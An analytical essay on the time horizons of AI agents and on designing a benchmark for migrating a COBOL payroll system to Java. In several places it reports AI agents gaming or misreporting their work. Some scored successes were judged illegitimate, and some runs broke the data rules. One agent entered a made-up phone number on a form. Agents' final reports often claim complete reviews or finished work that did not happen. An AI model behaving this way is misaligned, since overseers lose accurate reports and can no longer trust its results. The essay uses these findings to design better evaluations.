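*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

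METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press coverage reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

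A 50% chance of success is not much use to a bank. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's May 2026 figures for public models, which put the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a human, at about 12 hours with 50% success but only 1.5 hours with 80%.

### Very long and messy tasks

METR has warned since May 2026, in a notice on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set used there. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

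*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92.

According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those scored as successes to be illegitimate.

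METR's tasks are more self-contained than most real work and have a clear result that a program can check. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. The human times also come from people new to the task, so METR compares an agent with a new hire or a freelancer rather than with someone who knows the project well. This matters less for legacy systems, because the people who knew them well have often retired.

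Some results from real work are much lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI companies' own data with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

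Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap. He derives the long horizons from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements of those models, and some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible. But other evidence also suggests a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

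Much of this work had no oracle (a reliable way to check whether output is correct). Converting the water company's billing program does have one, so METR's cleaner tasks are a reasonable comparison for the conversion, but a poor one for deciding which of the old program's features anyone still needs.

METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A migration can be partly split in this way. Agents translated Bun's 1,448 files mostly in parallel, and the long task began when the files had to compile and run together. A port that would take one engineer a year is therefore easier to divide than a year of debugging, and judging it by length alone overstates its difficulty.

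### A constant rate of failure

A horizon gives one point on a curve, and a migration usually lies far beyond it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for the rest of the curve. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is its 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. With T at 40 hours, an agent completes half of its 40-hour tasks, a quarter of its 80-hour tasks and about one in a thousand of its 400-hour tasks.

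The rule would follow if a task were a long series of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Under it, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

When Ord compared this curve with METR's data, it fitted about as well as the logistic one and needed only one parameter per agent instead of two. But people's success fell more slowly than the curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would give about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the human data may mix strong and weak engineers.

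### Evidence that the rate is not constant

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

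In METR's May 2026 figures, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon rather than a third, which supports the change. A k of about 0.55 would produce that ratio, though both horizons have wide error margins.

The table shows what three curves predict for an agent at different multiples of its 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
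| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 8 times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |
| 40 times the horizon | One in a trillion | 0.2% | 4% |

For an agent with a one-week horizon, the last row corresponds to a port that would take one engineer most of a year. We can't tell from METR's tasks which figure is right, because almost none of them are that long. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data.

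The meaning of the falling rate is also unclear. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that results from many different tasks can't distinguish a rate that falls during each task from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on each old program, with a half-life of 2 hours on half of the programs and 20 hours on the other half. Its horizon over the whole set is about 5 hours, so a single constant rate would predict 7% success on 20-hour tasks. The agent would actually succeed on 25%, almost all of them on the easier programs, so its failure rate over the whole set seems to fall as tasks go on.

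In METR's data on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. A company with a single system to migrate therefore learns little from a 50% average, because its system may be one that the agent nearly always or almost never gets right.

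In experiments that count an agent's own steps, however, success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the failure rate rose during a run, and limiting how much text the model had to keep in view made the decline in success steeper. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) draws the same conclusion from 23,392 runs of ten models. One small model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. A constant failure rate would imply 33% success on tasks four times as long, but the model achieved only 22.2%.

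The averages in *Beyond pass@1* don't support such a general conclusion. Across the ten models, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while a constant failure rate would have lowered it to about 34%. Averaging strong and weak models exaggerates this difference, but success clearly fell less for some models than a constant failure rate implies.

### How errors add up, and what checks do

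These curves follow the same arithmetic as passing a whole set of tests. If a port takes 100 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result, the port succeeds 37% of the time.

Now suppose that checks catch nine errors in ten and the agent repairs everything they catch. Only one step in a thousand leaves an error behind, so the chance of success becomes

0.999^100 ≈ 90%

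If checks catch nine errors in ten, an agent can take ten times as many steps at the same risk of failure. It would complete 1,000 steps 37% of the time, whereas without checks it would almost certainly fail.

A port suits this kind of checking unusually well because the agent can compare its work with the old system after every step. But an agent doesn't repair every error a check catches. *SkillHorizon* (2026) measured how often five models met a goal within three further checks after failing one. The average was 84.4% on the smallest workloads and 69.6% on workloads about sixteen times as large. If agents repaired caught errors at those rates, the 90% in the example would fall to 79% and 69%, respectively.

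Some errors also stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late. In the billing program, an agent might misread the type of a customer field on the first day and discover the mistake only when it tests the year-end job, after hundreds of steps have relied on it.

A low success rate on a long task doesn't prove that the length makes each step harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a single repair 80% of the time. It should complete four independent repairs 0.8^4, or 41%, of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something about the longer task must be making the repairs harder, such as a cluttered record or damage from an earlier repair. By this standard, the argument from human failure holds only if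 migrations succeed less often than agents' success rates on the separate parts would predict. No published migration results test this, because nobody has scored the same agents on the parts separately.

The arithmetic also holds only if one mistake ruins the whole migration. That is true under an all-or-nothing benchmark but less often in practice. Bun went into wide use with at least 19 new bugs, and its developers fixed them as they appeared.

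### Why "2 to 17 weeks" says little about an agent

Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild the gotree toolkit, a range of about three doublings in task length. With METR's average slope for how success falls as tasks get longer, an agent that succeeds half the time on a two-week task would succeed only 14% of the time on a 17-week one. If the horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, doubles every 3.6 months, the range also covers about 11 months of AI progress, so the estimate is too wide to distinguish this year's best agents from last year's.

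More precise human times would only partly help predict how agents will do, because what slows a person down may not slow an agent. An engineer rebuilding gotree has to learn its file formats and type out thousands of lines. An agent may already know the formats and write the code in minutes, but then get stuck on a detail that the engineer would settle by asking a colleague.

Nguyen and Fithian measured how the time humans take on METR's 228 tasks relates to the tasks' difficulty for AI. Longer tasks were harder overall, but the relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. No one knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks that take months. In other domains, METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if human time predicts AI success too weakly.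 Applying the same test to migrations would require many migrations with known human times, and almost none exist.

Averaging only the successful attempts, as METR does, also distorts the human times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because some tasks are harder for people than the successful times suggest. The problem would be worse for migrations, because projects that never finish have no completion time.

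Opus 4.7 came within one test of rebuilding gotree completely. METR has not measured the model's time horizon, but its predecessor's was about 12 hours. With a 12-hour half-life, Ord's original rule gives a 1% chance of success at two weeks of work and almost no chance at 17 weeks. The near-success suggests that the time a person would need is a poor predictor of an agent's success on programs with clear outputs and hundreds of visible tests, though one result on a program chosen as the headline example can't refute a statistical rule.

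### Why human failures may overstate the difficulty

Large teams lose much of their effort to coordination. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, observed in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. A team of 5 has 10 such pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225.

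Adding agents to a project is easier than adding people. A new agent can read a written guide in seconds, and an engineer can start or stop sixty agents without hiring anyone. Agents still get in each other's way, as Bun's did at first, but banning a few commands fixed the problem there.

Speed removes other causes of failure. Over a five-year project, experienced staff leave and the law changes. If agents can convert the code in two weeks, the organisation can probably freeze the old system for that long, and the people who understand it are more likely to stay until the end. Netscape's long gap between releases would have mattered much less if the rewrite had taken a month.

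Procurement may also matter a little less. Officials cut functions from Phoenix to fit its budget. When computing costs a few hundred dollars, or even a hundred thousand, organisations have less reason to cut functions to save on programming. But they still have to buy the agents from a supplier, who has as much reason as any other to promise too much.

The agents' biggest advantage may be that failed attempts are easy to repeat. A company can't rerun a failed five-year programme, but it can delete an agent's work and try again the next day. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Comparing each port's output with the original system's helps the company recognise a successful attempt.

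Real attempts aren't independent, however. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time it tried them. If an agent always fails a third of its tasks, retrying can't raise its success rate above two thirds. Switching models may not help either, since different models often failed the same test in SWE Refactor Bench.

More time on one attempt also has limits. *SkillHorizon* followed runs in which an early check had failed. As the agents kept working, the share of tasks they completed rose from 13.6% to 70.8% on the smallest workloads, but only from 5.3% to 27.4% on the largest.

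### Why human failures may understate it

Some of the information a migration needs was never written down. Human teams could ask questions, as the airport's testers did, but an agent in a sealed container has no one to ask. A company could give the agent email and a list of contacts, though that may not be enough. The leading agents completed few of their assignments in SWE-CoWork, where the requirements were spread among simulated colleagues.

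An agent also cannot settle a dispute, such as whether the new billing program should keep rounding each charge down. If nobody at the company decides, the agent has to guess or stop, and a guess can pass every test and still be wrong for the business. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described a similar limit on agents' role at the company, whose researchers use them all day. Agents carried out well-defined tasks of up to a few days, while people set the priorities and decided whether to deploy a system.

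Cutover needs someone who can be held responsible. After TSB's failed migration, a regulator personally fined the bank's former chief information officer. An agent can prepare the evidence for a launch decision, but a person must be willing to sign off on it. People made many of their worst decisions at this stage, so converting code faster doesn't reduce that risk. It could even increase the risk if managers who have seen the code finished in two weeks lose patience with six months of parallel running.

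People may also cope better than agents with very long work. If Ord's k values reflect a real difference, and a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, then on tasks eight times that long the person would succeed about 22% of the time and the agent about 9%. This is weak evidence because the human k value may come from mixing people of different ability.

Long runs also fail in ways that have no close human equivalent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that condensing the record of a long run can drop safety rules given at the start, because nothing brings them up again until the agent breaks one. An agent told on the first day never to write to the live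 customer database might no longer have that instruction by the ninth day.

### Which causes carry over

| What goes wrong | For agents | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented rules and accidental behaviour | Carries over | Agents miss cases that neither the tests nor their own trials reach |
| Differences between languages | Carries over | They caused most of the bugs traced to Bun's port |
| Dirty or missing data | Carries over | The correct value may not exist in any file |
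| Skipped tests and rushed launches | Carries over | Managers still make these decisions |
| Coordination, training and staff turnover | Shrinks | Agents start quickly and work for days, not years |
| Requirements that change during the work | Shrinks | A short conversion gives them less time to change |
| Disputes with suppliers | Shrinks slightly | Programming costs less, but someone still sells the agents |
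| No access to staff or power to decide | New | Human teams could usually ask someone |
| Gaming the tests or losing instructions | Mostly new | These come from how agents are trained and run |

The causes that shrink with agents are mostly the ones that made human projects slow and expensive. Those that carry over or are new affect whether the result is correct and can be used safely. An organisation that applies the human record to agents should therefore expect much smaller overruns in conversion costs, but it has no reason to expect fewer surprises at cutover.

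The record of human failure is the weakest evidence about agents when the task is a port with a working oracle and good tests. Agents have already done work of this kind that would have taken people months, and a prediction based on the human record would have been too pessimistic. The record is stronger evidence about whole migrations, which also depend on information and decisions that the agent can't supply. Even then, it supports only a warning that short coding tasks leave those parts out, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents will fail.

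## How should a migration test for AI agents be built?

A realistic test would give an agent a private legacy system that still runs, along with some of the data, questions and decisions that surround the code. It would withhold many of the results used for scoring. Evaluators could afford to run such a test only a few times, so they would need to report each run in detail and run cheaper tests alongside it.

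### The payroll system

Suppose a British company pays 200,000 people every Friday on behalf of their employers, or about 10 million payslips a year. Its payroll system has 500,000 lines of COBOL, twenty years of records and hardly any tests. Batch jobs send files to a bank, a pension provider and the tax authority. The agent has to port the system to Java and a relational database so that every payslip and outgoing file stays the same, unless the company approves a difference.

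The legacy system should be private because a model can't have memorised code that nobody published. Agents can also look up public code while they work. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of video game programming, gave five agent configurations internet access on tasks taken from public projects. Four found the original source code and scored higher than they had offline.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set deals with only one. The payroll test would also need a sealed network. Because the agent sends the code it reads to the model's developer, the developer would need to agree not to keep the code or train on it. After several uses, the evaluators should treat the system as less private.

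Real pay records are personal data, so the evaluators have to replace them with invented ones. Invented records usually have too few faults, so the evaluators should first count the faults in the real records, such as missing start dates, and put the same faults into the invented ones at about the same rate.

### Recording what the old system does

When a system has no tests, evaluators can run it and save its output. Programmers call the results characterization tests, which record what a system does rather than what it should do, according to *Managing the Stochastic* (2025). Here, the evaluators run the COBOL program on a week's hours and pay rates and save the payslips and files it produces as the expected results.

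These tests require the new program to reproduce the old one's bugs. If the old program underpays holiday pay by a penny, a port that pays the right amount will fail. The evaluators therefore need a list of differences that the company has approved. *Managing the Stochastic* also warns that code which is hard to test in this way may be dead, may handle conditions that can't occur, or may depend on timing, so someone has to look at it.

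A parallel run supplies more realistic cases, including combinations that nobody would think to write down. Evaluators can replay a recorded year through both systems in a few days instead of waiting for live work. They have to control the systems' clocks, since a payroll program, for example, checks the date to decide which tax rules apply. The replay covers only situations that arose during that year.

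### The Locksmith Loop

*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, a paper by researchers at American Express, describes a way to generate missing cases called the Locksmith Loop. The method starts with a copy of the COBOL program in which simulated responses replace the files, databases and other programs it normally uses, so that it runs on an ordinary computer. A conventional translation tool produces the Java version, with one method for each COBOL paragraph (a named block of code).

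Six search algorithms then try different inputs and simulated responses to find cases that reach new branches. A branch is one outcome of a decision in the code, such as the "yes" side of a check for whether an employee is on maternity leave. When two rounds in a row reach no new branches, an AI agent proposes a change that forces execution into a blocked paragraph of code, such as overriding a value that the program would have read from a file. The tools make the same change in both programs.

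The change stays only if it reaches new branches and the two programs still agree. To agree, they must enter the same paragraphs, perform the same external operations in the same order, and finish with the same values. If they disagree, the agent can repair the translation tool. The search then starts again from the newly reached code.

| Program | Lines | Branches reached | Paragraphs reached |
|---|---|---|---|
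| CBACT01C, open source | 430 | 96.8% | 100% |
| CBSTM03A, open source | 924 | 74.0% | 96% |
| Internal American Express program | 4,114 | 91.9% | 95.1% |

The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted case, including all 166 for the largest program. Nearly all the COBOL paragraphs in the second open-source program ran, but more than a quarter of its branches never did. The paper's summary nonetheless describes coverage of both open-source programs as nearly complete.

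In the largest program, the search reached 110 of 142 paragraphs, and forced changes made 25 more reachable. Agreement after a forced change is weaker evidence, because it shows that both versions of a paragraph treat the same values alike, but not that the unaltered Java program would enter that paragraph at the right time. Comparing paragraphs also assumes that the Java copies the COBOL's structure. An agent that reorganised the payroll code would fail this check even if the new code behaved correctly, so the payroll test should compare only outputs and external operations.

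The researchers don't claim that these tests are enough to approve a migration, and they note that the comparison can miss differences in rounding. In their follow-up, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026), they tested a program of 33,429 lines without forcing paragraphs open, so every accepted case had to run from the program's normal starting point. The 849 cases reached 78.1% of the branches, and after 61 repairs the Java matched the COBOL in every case.

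They then planted 450 defects in the Java code, one at a time, and the test cases caught 47.6%. Where the cases ran the affected code, they caught every deleted write to a file and every skipped call. They caught none of the 45 rounding and precision errors, because few cases used values where rounding makes a difference. The researchers had also left out all runs that end in an error.

A payroll test is of little use if it can't detect rounding errors. Before any agent sees the test, the evaluators should plant errors in a copy of the COBOL code and count how many their recorded cases catch. If the cases miss planted rounding errors, the evaluators can add pay amounts on either side of every tax threshold and rounding point until the test detects those errors.

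### What 100,000 clean payslips prove

One wrong payslip proves that the port differs from the old system, but a run with no wrong payslips is only partial evidence that the two match. Statistics can quantify how strong that evidence is.

Suppose the port gets each payslip wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n payslips in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

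(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 100,000 clean payslips, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 100,000. The company issues 10 million payslips a year, so up to 300 of them could be wrong. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6 in 100,000, or 460 wrong payslips a year. To lower the 95% bound to ten errors a year, the evaluators would need 3 million clean payslips, or 15 weeks of pay runs.

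Drug researchers use the same rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody had in a trial. They can also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Subgroup limits are more useful for a payroll. If only 60 of the 100,000 payslips include maternity pay, the upper limit on the error rate for maternity pay is 3/60, or 5%.

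All of this assumes independent cases, and payslips are not very independent. If the 100,000 payslips come from 2,000 employees over 50 weeks, most of them repeat the same calculation for the same person. In the worst case they count as only 2,000 independent cases, and the limit rises to 15,000 errors a year.

The assumption fails for rare year-end rules. The British tax year ends on 5 April, which was a Friday in 2024, so people paid weekly on Fridays received a 53rd payment in that tax year. The tax-guidance group LITRG explains that employers must set an extra £242 of tax-free pay against such a payment. For any given weekly payday, a 53rd payment occurs only about once every five or six years.

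A port that lacks the rule will produce correct payslips in ordinary weeks, however many are tested. But on one Friday it will overcharge nearly every taxpayer on the payroll, by about £48 for someone on the basic rate. The errors all have one cause, so it makes no sense to treat them as a small chance of error on each of 10 million payslips. For the same reason, 200,000 correct payslips from that Friday would count as little more than one successful test of the rule.

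The evaluators therefore need two kinds of evidence. For ordinary pay, they can test a random sample and report its 3/n limit. For rare events, they should list every special rule in the code and the calendar, then test each one with the clock set to a date when it applies.

The limit also holds only for cases that the agent hasn't used for debugging. If the agent repairs its port after seeing a wrong payslip, that payslip is no longer evidence about the payslips nobody has checked.

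### Withheld tests and leftover COBOL

It is better to hide whole periods and whole rules than payslips chosen at random, because most of those would closely resemble visible ones. For example, the agent might get recorded pay runs from May to October, while the hidden tests include Christmas, the year end and an employer that joined in January. For the test to be fair, the agent must be able to discover every hidden behaviour by reading the code, running the old system or asking the client. The evaluators should calculate the 3/n limit from a separate set of cases, used only once, on the final submission.

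A migration test also has to check that the COBOL is gone, for the reasons that led Hong and colleagues to audit migrations separately from behaviour. One simple check is to rebuild the port from its source on a machine that has no COBOL compiler and no connection to the old system. This would catch a Java program that calls the old one, but not a COBOL interpreter written in Java that loads the old source as data. That port would pass every test, and the company would still have 500,000 lines of COBOL to maintain.

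Someone therefore has to read the new code, and the verdict can be close. In 35 of the 340 attempts that passed the audit by Hong and colleagues, the model's three answers to at least one question split two to one. When the test uses a single large system, the evaluators can have two engineers read the port separately and then settle their disagreements. Before the test, the evaluators should decide whether a line-by-line translation counts as a migration and tell the agent what they decided.

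### Converting the records

The agent should also convert the twenty years of records. The old code won't explain every fault in them. For example, if two people have the same National Insurance number, programming alone can't establish whose it is.

The evaluators can check that each employee's total pay and tax for the year match in both systems. They should also check that the agent either converted each faulty record by a documented rule or listed it for a person to correct, and they should deduct marks if it made up a value.

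Agents sometimes make up values. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it published in the App Store. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent entered a fictional one, although it had earlier asked for help with a missing password. Apple approved the app, and the researchers found the number only when they read the logs.

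### A change in the middle

Partway through the work, the company should release a new version of the old system, perhaps with a different pension rate and a correction to sick pay. The evaluators write this version in advance and record new expected results from it. The agent gets only the release note that the company's own programmers would get.

Agents work at different speeds, so if the change came on a fixed date, some would not have started on pensions and others would already have finished. It would be fairer to make the change when the port first completes a full pay run, or halfway through the time allowed if it hasn't done so by then. Afterwards the evaluators should also rerun all the earlier tests, except those whose results were meant to change.

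### A client who volunteers nothing

In the payroll test, the client would know things that are not in the code. For example, the pension provider might reject any file that arrives after 6 p.m. If the agent asks which files go to the provider, the client names the file but mentions the deadline only if the agent also asks about timing.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a client of this kind on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs. One model played the client, and a second checked that each reply was accurate and answered only what was asked. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking anything, 49% when it could ask questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The difference between 49% and 75% suggests that agents miss a lot by not asking the right questions. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% when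 it could ask questions.

Agents in SWE-Clar had to ask all their questions before they began to code. That wouldn't suit a migration, where many questions come up only when two outputs differ, so the payroll client should be available throughout.

A client played by a model may give different agents different answers. *ClarEval* (2026) avoids this with a client that follows fixed rules and scripts. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) avoids it by using a model only to match each question to a requirement written in advance, with a limit of 16 questions. The *ICAE-Bench* method seems best for the payroll, since agents can phrase questions freely and still get the same facts.

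The test should include some decisions that the agent needs permission to make. For example, the payroll manager might agree to correct the penny error in holiday pay, but only if the agent points it out. An agent that corrects it without asking has changed people's pay without permission, even though the new amount is right.

### Rehearsing cutover and rollback

At the end, the agent writes a plan and scripts for the switch, and the evaluators use them to rehearse it on a copy of the company's computers. The rehearsal covers a simulated weekend and the following working week, during which staff continue to enter new employees and changed bank details.

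Then, on Wednesday evening, the bank rejects part of the payment file, and the company has to return to the old system before Friday. The evaluators check that everyone gets paid exactly once. Restoring last week's database would bring the old system back but lose the bank details that staff have entered since Monday. Rerunning the whole payment file would pay some people twice, because the bank has already accepted part of it.

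A person should decide whether to launch, but the evaluators can score the evidence the agent provides. In some rehearsals, the evaluators should introduce a serious fault that the agent has no time to repair. The agent should then advise postponing the launch. The executives in charge of Canada's Phoenix system failed to postpone theirs.

### What to report

The main result should be whether the agent completed the whole migration under the stated conditions. The share of tests passed should be reported alongside it, because agents can rank differently on the two measures.

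Evaluators should group errors by their consequences. In a payroll migration, an unpaid employee, a wrong tax record and a misplaced line on a payslip each count as one mismatch, but they are not equally serious. For each cause, evaluators should report the number of people affected and the amount of money involved, without combining them into one score. A missing rounding rule might then appear as a penny on each of a million payslips, and a lost record as £2,000 owed to one person.

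Testers should record every human intervention and the reason for it. The app agent tested by Kapoor and colleagues needed five interventions. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four, and the agent caused one by losing track of where it had stored some credentials. In the payroll test, having to remind the agent about the pension file would count against it, but having to restart a crashed server would not.

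Cost should include the hours people spend preparing and checking the work as well as the model's fees, and should be broken down by activity. The iPhone app cost about $1,000, but only $25 went to building and submitting it. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

#### Repeated runs

An agent's result on one run doesn't reliably predict its result on the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent tried 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time.

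Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the range of the six averages. If they had compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that reliable comparisons would take about 39 to 113 runs of each pairing. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so evaluators should check for rule-breaking before comparing results.

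The payroll evaluators might manage five runs. If an agent succeeds in all five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, since an agent with that rate would succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. The evaluators should publish all five results and avoid ranking agents with similar results.

#### Later maintenance

The company will have to change the Java code for years, so the evaluators should give a new agent and a human programmer the finished port and a set of typical change requests, such as adding a new type of student loan deduction. They could then measure how often and how quickly each succeeds.

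Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, did something similar with 100 series of changes to Python projects. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers' changes, mainly because the agents' code already failed some of the earlier tests. When the inherited code passed all of those tests, the researchers found no measurable disadvantage. This is encouraging for a port that passes its tests, but half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and a badly organised system of 500,000 lines could be much harder to change.

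A migration test can also measure the code itself, since a ported payroll system could pass every test with all its pay calculations in one enormous function. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) calculates how much of a program's complexity is in very complex functions, because agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions.

#### The agent's own account

A company that didn't watch the work will rely on the agent's final report, so the test should score that report separately. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the files it had skipped. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as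 agents that had opened every file.

False claims are also common in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. The errors seem mostly to overstate how much was finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents built other agents, all nine unsupported reports were claims that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

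The payroll agent should therefore finish with a list of every job, file and rule, each marked as converted, tested or unfinished. The evaluators can compare each entry with the logs and the hidden tests. An agent that converts 90% of the system and correctly lists the rest as unfinished may be more useful than one that converts 97% and reports that it has finished.

### Is such a test worth the money?

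A single attempt could be expensive. The agents that rewrote Bun, a program of similar size, used about $165,000 worth of computing. At that price, testing one agent would cost $825,000 for five runs and $6.4 million for 39. Recording the old system's behaviour, writing the client's answers and checking the result would add to the cost. Prices may fall, but developers will probably also let agents work for longer.

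With so few runs, the test can't rank similar agents or give a precise success rate. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit for large, realistic evaluations in general, but argue that they can still reveal what an agent can do before the ability becomes widespread. One completed payroll migration would show that such a migration is possible, but not that a company's next attempt will work.

The test is also hard to reproduce because outsiders can't obtain the private system, just as they can't obtain the COBOL that Ferenczi and colleagues used. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing an agent's logs so that others can at least check the analysis. But these logs would contain the payroll code the agent had read, so publishing them would end the privacy that made the test worthwhile. A reasonable compromise is to show the logs to outside reviewers in confidence and publish them when the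 evaluators stop using the system.

A claim that an agent can complete a migration needs evidence about more than the code conversion, so the test should also include questions to a client and a cutover weekend. An agent that never learns about a pension provider's deadline, for example, may still be an excellent programmer. That is a good reason to score the conversion separately, so that anyone who only wants to compare programming ability can ignore the other scores.

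The simulated company is also much simpler than a real one, with no managers who leave halfway through or unions that reject a change. An agent that fails in the simulation would probably fail in a real company too, but success there is weaker evidence that the agent would succeed in a real company.

Tests of different sizes address some of these objections. Most runs would migrate small pieces of the payroll system, and only a few would migrate all of it.

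| Test | Size | Runs per agent | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pay rules | A few hundred lines each | 50 or more | Ranking agents, finding typical errors |
| One subsystem, such as pensions | About 20,000 lines | About 10 | Measuring reliability on connected code |
| The whole conversion, with data | 500,000 lines | 3 to 5 | Finding out whether the parts work together |
| The whole migration, with the client, the change and the cutover | 500,000 lines | 1 or 2 | Finding out what else goes wrong |

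The smaller tests also make the large ones easier to interpret. If an agent converts each of 25 subsystems correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it should convert all 25 correctly in 28% of its attempts. A much lower rate would mean that size itself causes problems. Five runs would provide only weak evidence, however, because an agent with a 28% success rate has about a one in five chance of failing all five.

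The order of the tests also matters, because a developer that has read transcripts from the pension subsystem test already knows part of the larger one. The evaluators should either run the whole migration first or take the small tests from a different payroll system.
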